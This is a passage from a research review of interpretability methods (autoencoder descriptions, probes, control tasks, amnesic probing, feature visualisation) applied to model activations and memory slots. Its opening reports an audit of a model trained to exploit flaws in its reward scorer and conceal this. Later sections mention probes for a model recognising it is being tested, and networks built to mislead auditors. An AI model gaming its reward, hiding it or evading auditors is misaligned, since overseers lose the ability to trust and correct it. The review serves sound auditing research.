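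Another success is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing program identified this motive with the help of an autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents describing the flaws. But the autoencoder's verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its parameters already contained knowledge of those documents. The motive it described may have come from the vector or from that knowledge.

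### What rebuilding the vector guarantees

A good reconstruction shows that the description, together with the reconstructor, contains enough information to locate the vector. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can be false and still provide this information. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. This claim can still improve the reconstruction because the name points the reconstructor toward Korean history.

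*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the distinction on one released autoencoder by comparing how closely the reconstructor matched a vector when given different descriptions. The original description gave a closer match than a description from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies with one claim changed to something false only 60.2% of the time. With a sample of 35 and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. Rewording the descriptions made little difference, so a private code between the two models doesn't explain the failure. However, Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. If some of the altered claims were already false before the change, those comparisons were between two false claims, which would push the result toward 50%.

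A description can also score well by copying the input text. Bazzani and Mossing built an autoencoder that received the vectors for 12 neighboring tokens, and it explained about 0.8 of the variance. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text, instead of a description, explained 0.64. The 12-vector autoencoder's descriptions copied an average of 11 consecutive tokens exactly, compared with about 3 for the standard version.

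Better reconstructions do not always come with more useful descriptions. Early in a long training run, the descriptions became better at revealing when a book was written and which method the model might have used for a mathematics problem. Later they became worse at both, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training replaced this information with details that helped the reconstructor more.

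Stronger support for the descriptions comes from editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its vector at the line break mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. Adding the difference between these vectors to the model's own vector made the model switch to the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, they changed a description to say that even numbers were punished instead of rewarded, and the model gave odd numbers more often.

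Šekrst and Geld interpret the second result more cautiously. The edit adds new content, and the model may respond to it as it would to a new instruction, so the test doesn't show whether the original vector represented a belief about rewards. The same doubt applies to the couplet, because pushing the model toward "mouse" might work even if the vector had never contained a plan to write "rabbit".

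### Invented detail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often the descriptions made false claims about the input text. The rate was substantial and stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about names and quotations, and claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference varied too much to be a useful test of individual claims.

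Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward from another language model that checked the descriptions. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague, since a vague claim is harder to get wrong. Applying it for a short phase at the end made the claims more accurate with less loss of detail. The checker compared claims with the text before the token and with likely continuations, and ignored anything it couldn't verify. This included claims about what the model was thinking, so the improvement doesn't show that these claims, which auditors care about most, became more accurate.

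Descriptions can also omit things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the vector may still contain it.

### Describing an influence without its effect

An auditor often needs to know why a model gave an answer, for example whether a user's stated opinion changed it or the model would have given it anyway. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* (Sood, 2026) examines this question in a small independent audit of two released autoencoders, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model.

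Sood asked each model survey questions with and without an influence, such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. The influence counted as successful if the model switched to the suggested option. Sood then used a simple classifier to predict three facts from the words in the description. On the survey questions, the classifier's AUROC was up to 0.992 for the model's answer, at least 0.814 for the direction of the influence where this could be measured, and only 0.577 to 0.601 for whether the influence had changed the answer.

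On a second collection of questions, the last score was much higher, at 0.829 to 0.920. But this collection contains only 32 distinct claims, and the similar wording of its questions may have helped the classifier. Sood added to some descriptions a sentence saying that the opinion had changed the answer. The reconstructor did no better with this sentence than with its opposite, so training probably doesn't reward the verbaliser for including such a statement.

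A larger study reached a similar conclusion in more natural settings. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behavior from ordinary conversations and measured the effect of editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30.

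They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. Opus could read the conversation and, in some versions of the test, also query an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder about the target's internal vectors. Neither tool improved its predictions for either target model. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Opus, and after a night of automated tuning by Claude Fable 5. The autoencoder's descriptions usually covered both the feature to be edited and the behavior, but they included a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

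Bazzani and Mossing included a related test in which a mark next to a wrong answer sometimes misled the model. The descriptions contained some information about whether the mark had changed the answer, but neither longer training nor any of their improvements to the method increased it. They suspect there is little more to find. That is plausible, since a vector comes from one run of the model, and the question is how that run differs from another that never took place. Sood's results, however, suggest that the descriptions leave something out, because a classifier trained on the vectors themselves scored 0.06 to 0.28 higher than one trained on the descriptions.

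### From activations to memory slots

No one seems to have published a test of a general-purpose verbaliser on memory slots. The closest work on compressed context is Li's *ReconSpan*, in which a model trained to read compressed vectors identified a text's topic but rarely its exact last word. Fixed slots most closely resemble soft prompts, which are also sets of learned numbers with no source text. Khashabi and colleagues made soft prompts that read as irrelevant text.

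*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) applied Patchscopes to soft prompts for five tasks and often obtained accurate descriptions, especially from the prompts that worked best. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that most choices of layers for this method gave nonsense, and trained a verbaliser instead. For each of 5,500 artificial classification tasks, they learned a soft prompt of 20 vectors and trained the verbaliser to list the task's five categories from it. On tasks not used in training, its lists contained 80% of the correct categories.

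One of these tasks was to sort sentences about medicines into analgesics, antifungals, antibiotics, antivirals and antipyretics. The verbaliser listed the first four and added "antiseptic", which fits so well with the others that only someone who knew the task would notice the error. The verbaliser may also have relied partly on its prior for the correct categories, because the categories in each task are closely related and a model that has recovered two or three can guess more.

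Kongsomjit and colleagues also trained a second verbaliser on more varied tasks and tested its descriptions as prompts in place of the original soft prompts. On average, the descriptions retained 32% of the soft prompts' performance. The same test would suit memory slots because it measures how much of a vector's effect the description captures, whereas a good reconstruction may depend on details that have no effect.

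An existing verbaliser would probably work better on slots that closely resemble activations. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) combines a prompt's activations, with weights, into a single vector that stays close to the activations of the most important words. A verbaliser trained on activations has a reasonable chance of describing such a vector accurately. It is less likely to succeed with the crammed vectors that researchers find by search, since two of them can produce the same passage and have little else in common.

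Mixing vectors also affects what a description can recover. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of neighboring tokens before describing them. The secret word became harder to recover as they included more tokens, because it was prominent at only one position. Averaging made it easier to detect signs that the model was making something up, as long as all the tokens came from the invented passage. A description of a slot that blends many inputs may therefore capture what they share well but any single input poorly.

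Training a verbaliser on the slots themselves would avoid the mismatch, but it takes many examples. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes models that learn to explain the rows of a sparse autoencoder's table using only the numbers in them. Such tables can have many thousands of rows, while MemAE's memory for digits has only 100 slots. A memory that is rewritten for each input can supply enough examples. Its source text is also known, so researchers could check descriptions against the text and compare them with answers from a model that sees only the text.

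Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two signs that a description is reliable, but neither is easy to use for a fixed slot, which has no source text to search for a theme and no neighboring tokens whose descriptions might agree. Researchers could still have the verbaliser describe shuffled rows of the table as a control, and check whether those descriptions are equally specific. They would also need to keep track of each slot's length, because an activation oracle receives the same input for slots that point in the same direction, such as (1, 2) and (10, 20). At equal weight, the second of these contributes ten times as much to a read.

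## Decoding compared with probing

Pictures and descriptions of a slot are hard to score because they can contain anything. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a single property of a vector, such as which digit it represents, so researchers can count its mistakes.

### How a probe works

Researchers usually train a linear probe like this:

1. Run the network, with its parameters frozen, on many inputs for which they know the answer, and save the internal vector $h$ for each input.
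2. Give every possible answer a score by multiplying $h$ by a matrix $A$ and adding a vector $b$. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $p = \text{softmax}(Ah + b)$.
3. Adjust only $A$ and $b$ until the correct answers get high probabilities.
4. Test the probe on new inputs, and compare its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer.

A probe tests only for a property that the researcher chose in advance. A probe for digit class returns a digit for every vector and can't reveal that the vector also encodes slant. A decoded picture may show the slant, or a feature that nobody thought to test for, but it has no error rate, and two viewers may disagree about what it shows.

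A probe can also find information that the decoder ignores. The decoded prototypes of cars described earlier all had the same average color, so they did not show whether the codes contained information about color. A probe trained to predict color from the codes of individual cars could answer that question.

A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that such a probe tests only whether information is linearly readable. Suppose a vector of two numbers represents a seven when the numbers have the same sign and a one when the signs differ. The vector determines the digit exactly, but a linear probe would do badly because no straight line separates the sevens from the ones.

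### When the probe learns the answer itself

A strong probe can learn the task from its training labels, much as a strong decoder can supply the picture. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in a sentence. Their probes sorted words into 45 parts of speech. Even if the vectors only identified the word, a probe could score well by memorising that "dog" is a noun.

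The control task gives each distinct word a random part of speech and keeps it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
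| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task. But the large probe also learned most of the meaningless labels, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised many of those labels.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. The probe still reached 96.3% accuracy on a version of the model whose sentence-level layers were untrained.

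*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels comes only from the probe. To learn those labels, the probe also needs vectors that identify each word. The paper's own kind of probe scored 74.5% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity may therefore reflect the vectors as well as the probe.

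Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. In the paper's main results, all 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they had found something besides position.

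### Removing the property

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is available. To find out whether a model uses it, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove the property and see whether the model's behavior changes:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Delete the directions the probe uses. For a direction $u$ of length 1, this means replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot u)\,u$.
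3. Train a new probe on what is left and delete its directions too. Continue until no linear probe does clearly better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Let the rest of the model work with the altered vectors. For comparison, delete the same number of random directions.

They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words. Before any removal, it predicted about 94% of them correctly.

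| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
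| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes found the phrase boundaries easily, yet removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, though six is a small number for judging a correlation. In this test, BERT could see the words it was predicting. When those words were hidden, removing phrase starts lowered its accuracy by 0.8 points and removing phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, both somewhat more than removing random directions did.

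The large drops at the top of the table are less informative than they look. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property. The procedure had used 779 and 765 directions for these two, and BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so removing that many at random leaves almost nothing.

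A more precise method, mean projection, deletes one direction per class, the difference between the average vector for that class and the average for all the others. Removing grammatical relations this way deleted 41 directions and lowered word prediction to 79.5%. Removing detailed parts of speech deleted 45 and lowered it to 65.4%. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at about 94%. BERT does seem to use both properties, but these drops of 15 and 29 points are much smaller than the original drops of 87 and 82.

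### How reliable probes are

Recent studies have found accurate probes that detect something other than their intended target. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines probes meant to show whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes on test questions and ordinary chat messages, which also differ in layout. Devbunova trained such a probe and then rewrote chat messages in the layout of test questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests, but none of the conversational test prompts.

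Training on all four combinations of purpose and layout cut the first error to 7.2% and brought recognition of the conversational prompts to 100%. However, the conversational prompts used in training and testing all came from a single collection of dialogues, so the new probe may have learned to recognise the collection. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends checking for this by training a second probe to predict which dataset each input came from. If the second probe is as accurate as the main probe, the main probe may be detecting the dataset.

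A probe can also predict the right property from a direction that the model ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens in probes that predict a number. They split the vectors into uncorrelated directions. If the vectors have variance $\sigma^2$ along a direction, and $c$ is that direction's covariance with the target, the probe gives it the weight

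$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose that one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe depends mostly on a direction along which the vectors barely vary. With $\lambda/n = 0.01$, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.1.

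Emneby and colleagues tested this on the birth years of people known to Llama-2-7B. They took the part of one person's vector that lies along the probe's direction, copied it into another person's vector, and checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match. The squared error was 13.7 for the probe without a penalty, the same as when nothing was copied, and 7.1 for a probe with a well-chosen penalty. Testing the probe without a penalty on new people would have revealed the problem, because its prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small transformer, the probe without a penalty was about ten times more accurate on new data than the probe with one, and changing the vector along its direction still had almost no effect.

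A vector can also strongly influence a model's output when probes read it poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports this for vectors in the middle layers of vision models that count objects. These vectors strongly influenced the count, although probes read the count poorly from them. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the objects' vectors, but patching those vectors had no effect.

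Removal tests can also mislead if they remove too little. Suppose a vector contains the same number twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read $y$ from the second copy, and so can the model. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found this pattern in small networks trained to keep track of a running state, such as whether a string of bits so far contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted the probe's direction, a new probe was as accurate as the old one. On two of the three tasks, deleting a single direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting up to 100 directions, chosen by repeated probing, removed 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while random deletions of the same size removed at most 3.9%. A memory with several nearly identical slots has the same kind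 of redundancy.

### Too few slots to probe

Most of these studies had thousands of vectors. A fixed memory for digits may have only 50 or 100 slots, which causes three problems.

First, a linear probe can fit such a small table perfectly whatever the labels are. Barring coincidences, it can sort up to $d + 1$ vectors of $d$ numbers into any two groups. MEMGAN has 50 slots of 64 numbers, and the model in *Learning to Generate with Memory* has layers with 70 and 30 slots of 500 numbers. In each case, a probe could fit labels assigned to the slots by coin toss.

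Holding back some slots for testing exposes this, but leaves too few to measure accuracy well. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, studied the same problem in brain imaging. With 100 test cases and a true accuracy of 75%, the measured accuracy can easily be off by 7 percentage points in the ideal case, and is typically off by about 10 in practice. The same calculation for 20 test slots gives an error of about 16 points in the ideal case.

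A fixed slot has no correct label. If someone labels the slots by looking at their decoded pictures, a probe trained on those labels learns to predict the pictures, so it can't serve as an independent check on them.

Larger memories are easier to probe. The clothing model in *Memorization Precedes Generation* has 4,096 slots of 256 numbers, and by the end of training it spreads its examples over the whole memory. A researcher could label each slot with the most common class among the images that match it best.

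For a small memory, it is better to probe the reads. The 60,000 training images of MNIST give 60,000 read vectors with known digits. If the addressing weights $w_i$ sum to one, a linear probe with weights $a$ and constant $b$ gives a read the score

$$a \cdot \hat{z} + b = \sum_i w_i\,(a \cdot m_i + b).$$

The score of a read is therefore the weighted average of its slots' scores. For example, suppose the earlier slots (4, 0), (0, 5) and (−2, 10) have weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A probe with $a = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$ gives the slots scores of 4, −5 and −12, and the read a score of 0.6. A probe trained on reads can thus also score individual slots, but its measured error rate applies only to reads, and a slot may lie far from every read.

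The linear classifier in *Learning to Generate with Memory* takes as input the features that the encoder computes from each image. The encoder has no access to the memory, so the classifier is not a probe of it. The classifier identified 98.03% of test digits, against 97.90% for the model without a memory, a difference of only 13 images out of 10,000.

When a network writes its slots anew for each input, a probe has plenty of examples to train on. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, studied models that divide a picture into objects and are meant to give each object its own slot. They trained probes on the slots from 10,000 images to predict properties such as shape and color, and tested them on 2,000 more. Nobody knows in advance which slot holds which object, so an algorithm paired them up. In some tests it chose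 the pairs that best fit the probe's predictions. This can inflate the probe's score, so the team also reported the best score possible without looking at the image.

Models that reconstructed these artificial scenes more accurately also tended to have slots from which probes could predict the properties better. *QASA* (2026) applies similar probes to photographs, but notes that papers on such models use different set-ups, which makes their results hard to compare.

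### Memory signatures

In *Understanding Recurrent Neural State Using Memory Signatures*, Koppula, Sim and Chin (2018) used a method that lies between decoding and probing. They studied recurrent networks that process text one character at a time and store information about earlier characters in a vector that they update at every step. They froze each network and trained a separate decoder for each layer and each number of steps back. For example, the decoder for five steps back predicts the input character from five steps earlier. The decoders' accuracies together form the network's memory signature.

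These decoders recover the input itself, as other decoders do, and like probes, they have a known right answer and an error rate. Recall declined steadily as the number of steps increased. Networks with 640 numbers in their memory retained much more than those with 80. In networks with four layers, recall was worse in the deeper layers, and doubling the depth of the decoders there raised it by less than 5%. In a network trained on Shakespeare, recall of "q" was good but prediction of when one would come next was poor, and the reverse was true for "y".

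The decoders were large, generally with at least as many parameters as the recurrent part of the network, so a decoder could fill in letters from spelling patterns it learned in training. If the vector retains only "ueen", the decoder can add the "q". Koppula and colleagues report no control task. Training the same decoder on the later letters alone would show how well it can predict the missing ones.

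The method would suit slots that a network overwrites gradually, such as those in SMART, the video memory described earlier. Training separate decoders to recover content written one, two or three updates ago would show how quickly old content becomes unrecoverable.

### A slot that decodes to a "7"

Suppose that a memory of 100 slots has learned from all ten digits, and that slot 12 decodes to a slanted 7 with a stroke 2 pixels wide. A researcher trains two linear probes on reads from the training images, one to predict the digit and the other to predict stroke width. On reads from new images, the digit probe is right 96% of the time, and the width probe has an average error of 0.3 pixels. For slot 12, the digit probe gives a probability of 60% to a 7 and 35% to a 9, and the width probe predicts 3.1 pixels.

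| Method | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for digit class | Reads contain the digit class, and slot 12 lies on the side of the sevens, not far from the nines | Everything about the slot except its class |
| Probe for stroke width | Reads contain the width, whether or not the decoder uses it | Whether 0.3 pixels is a fair estimate of the error for a slot |
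| Picture | The decoder turns slot 12 into a slanted 7, although nobody asked about slant | Whether the slant and the width come from the slot or the decoder |

The two widths differ. The decoder may ignore width and draw a typical stroke, the probe may depend on a feature that usually varies with width, or slot 12 may be too unlike any read for the probe's output to mean much. One could test the first explanation by decoding reads from images with thin and thick strokes.

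None of the three methods could establish that the network uses slot 12 to reproduce sevens. That would require a test that alters the slot during ordinary reads. The methods also couldn't show that slot 12 is a unit, because both probes would be just as accurate with a re-mixed table that supplies the same reads.

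## Decoding compared with feature visualisation

Decoding and probing start from a vector inside the network, whereas feature visualisation looks for an input that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Decoding and feature visualisation can suggest different interpretations of the same memory slot, because the inputs that make the network read the slot need not resemble what the slot adds to the output.

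### Activation maximisation

A unit is a part of a network, such as a neuron, whose response to an input $x$ is a single number, its activation $s(x)$. Activation maximisation is a search for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x\,\bigl[\,s(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\bigr].$$

The penalty $R(x)$ is large for images that look unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step, the researcher calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the score. The network's parameters stay fixed.

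*SALVE* (2025) applies this method with one penalty on large pixel values and another on abrupt differences between neighboring pixels. Random transformations of the image at every step discourage patterns that work only in one exact arrangement of pixels.

Another, much simpler option is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and display the ones that produce the highest activations.

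### The two sides of a slot

Activation maximisation could be applied to a slot by treating its addressing weight $w_i(x)$ as the activation. It would then search for an input that makes the network read slot $i$ as heavily as possible. This search runs through the encoder and the addressing step, whereas decoding the slot uses only the decoder.

Even in MemAE, where one row serves as both key and value, decoding and feature visualisation can give different results. The slots (0, 5) and (−2, 10) from the earlier example have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so an input that matches one well also matches the other well. But the second vector is about twice as long and points in a slightly different direction, so the decoder may turn the two into quite different pictures. The difference can be larger when keys and values are separate. For example, a key might match nines in general while its value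 only adjusts their slant.

Researchers have measured such mismatches in language models. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature (a direction in the model's internal vectors) that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when amplified. The feature seems to promote the idea of war in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". This would be hard to guess from only the sentences that activate the feature or only the text the model writes when it is amplified.

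The team compared two kinds of feature description. One kind came from the texts that activated a feature most, the other from the words it promoted. They tested each description in two ways:

- **Inputs.** A language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average.
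- **Outputs.** The researchers amplified the feature and, separately, two random features. A language model then judged which of the three resulting sets of text matched the description.

Descriptions based on inputs generally did better on the first test and worse on the second. For one group of features in the model Gemma 2, they led to the right set of text in 49.2% of cases on the second test, compared with 56.5% for descriptions based on promoted words and 33% for guessing. Descriptions that used both kinds of evidence did best overall.

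Vocabulary projection doesn't show whether the projected words describe what activates a vector or what the vector makes the model write. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe one Gemma 2 feature that projects to "primary" and another that projects to "hair". The first activates on the word "primary", but amplifying it doesn't make the model write that word. With extreme amplification, the model repeats "school", as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. The words that most activate the second feature are not among its projected words, but amplifying it makes the model write about hair. Few features scored high both for reflecting their inputs and for promoting their projected words. The features that reflected their inputs were mostly in early layers, and those that promoted their projected words were mostly in late ones.

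The language model in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) writes its memory slots while reading a text, so researchers can trace a slot back to the token that served as its address, the token stored as its value and the surrounding passage. In one case study, the model had to repeat a six-digit number hidden in a long text. Some of the slots it read held the wrong digit, but the 16 slots it combined still gave the right number.

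### Searching through a generator

Without a penalty, activation maximisation tends to produce unrecognisable images. There are so many possible images that some excite a unit strongly without resembling anything it responds to in practice. Researchers therefore added penalties and other constraints, such as blurring the image during the search.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced most of these hand-made constraints with an image generator $G$. Instead of changing pixels, they searched for a latent vector $y$:

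$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y\,\bigl[\,s(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\|\,\bigr], \qquad \lambda = 0.005.$$

They also kept each number in $y$ within a range based on real photographs. The resulting picture, $G(\hat{y})$, is a decoded vector, but the search found this vector, whereas in ordinary decoding the network supplies it.

The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the internal vectors of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, partly through adversarial training, which favours sharp pictures. The results looked far more realistic than earlier visualisations. They were best for networks with CaffeNet's design and worse for two other designs, though those networks were also deeper, which may also have made the search harder. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated a neuron and how recognisable the picture was.

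The main objection to this approach, stated by Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) in *VITAL*, is that nobody can tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator. For example, Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the picture for a lawn-mower neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron responds to grass. But a generator trained on photographs may draw grass around a lawn mower even if the neuron doesn't respond to it. One could check by covering the grass in real photographs and measuring the neuron's activation.

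Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection by training three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes of photographs and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered classes, they cut the photographs into quarters and rearranged the quarters, swapped the color channels, or blurred the photographs. They then visualised all three networks with the same generator. Neurons for ordinary classes gave natural-looking pictures, while neurons for altered classes gave cut-up objects, false colors or washed-out details.

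They concluded that the visualisations closely reflect what the neurons have learned. The experiment shows that the generator can produce unnatural pictures when a neuron responds to them, so coherent shapes and natural colors don't come from the generator alone. But it doesn't show where every detail comes from. When a neuron responds equally well with or without a detail, the generator determines whether it appears. The grass could be such a detail.

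Simple penalties cause the same problem. As Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out, maximising $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

$$e^{s(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}.$$

The second factor is a prior. If $R$ penalises abrupt differences between pixels, the pictures come out smooth, whether or not the unit responds to smoothness.

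### Can people predict activations from the pictures?

If a picture helps someone understand a unit, that person should be able to predict how the unit will respond to new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The reference images were either real photographs or synthetic images made with a popular form of activation maximisation.

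In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. Without any reference images, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

The second experiment, with 23 participants, varied how many images they saw. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was about 64% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, it was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and accuracy was not significantly higher for units that looked especially easy to interpret.

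Photographs may have an unfair advantage in this test because the new images are photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues argue that the purpose is to explain how the network handles natural inputs. They also deliberately made the test easy by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's range. Accuracy would probably be lower for more typical pairs.

A harder test is to predict the effect of an intervention. For *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two copies of each photograph that strongly activated a unit. In one copy they covered the square whose covering lowered the activation most, and in the other the square whose covering lowered it least. The 323 participants, recruited online, had to pick the copy with the higher activation. There were separate groups for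 each kind of reference image.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs (first experiment) | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs or other alternatives | 92% | 66% to 67% |

The 92% is for photographs alone. In the harder test, the alternatives also included a mixture of synthetic and real images, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. Every kind of reference image helped, but none was significantly better than another. Two simple rules reached 63% without using the reference images. One was to choose the copy in which the main object is less covered, and the other was to choose the copy whose square hides less contrast. The two lead researchers also did the task and were only 1 to 6 points more accurate than the online participants.

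Synthetic images contain some information about a unit, but photographs contain at least as much and are easier to obtain. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports a similar comparison of nine vision models, in which neither a larger network nor more training data made units easier to interpret.

### Does the network process the pictures like ordinary images?

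A synthetic image can activate a unit through different units in earlier layers than natural images do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) checked this for the last layer of Inception V1, where each unit stands for a known class. If a synthetic image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats do.

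Similarity here is the rank correlation between activations in a given layer, scaled so that photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, synthetic images scored near 0, so a synthetic cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third.

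Some of this is harmless, since a picture can have unnatural textures and still show the right object. But the low scores extended into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images. They tested one visualisation method in detail, and they say that passing the check would not prove a method trustworthy. (They also built networks with misleading visualisations, which shows that an outside auditor can't rely on the pictures.)

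Their mathematical argument applies to any method that shows only the extremes of a unit's response. Suppose two units respond to a single number between 0 and 1, one with $f(x) = x$ and the other with $g(x) = x^{10}$. Both have a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, so their visualisations are identical. At $x = 0.8$, the first unit's response is 0.8 and the second's is about 0.11. Someone who knew only the extremes couldn't tell whether a unit's response at $x = 0.8$ was closer to its maximum or its minimum.

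Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem remains for neural networks in general, and even for much simpler functions. Guaranteeing accurate prediction requires very strong assumptions, such as the response being a straight line in a single variable. The proof concerns worst cases, so it is compatible with the 82% accuracy that people achieved with synthetic images. They recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis, and combining them with real examples.

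The check on earlier layers would also work for decoded slots. A researcher could pass the decoded picture through the encoder and compare the picture's activations in each layer with those of real inputs for which the network reads the slot heavily. Low similarity would suggest that the picture is a poor guide to how the network handles those inputs.

### Newer methods

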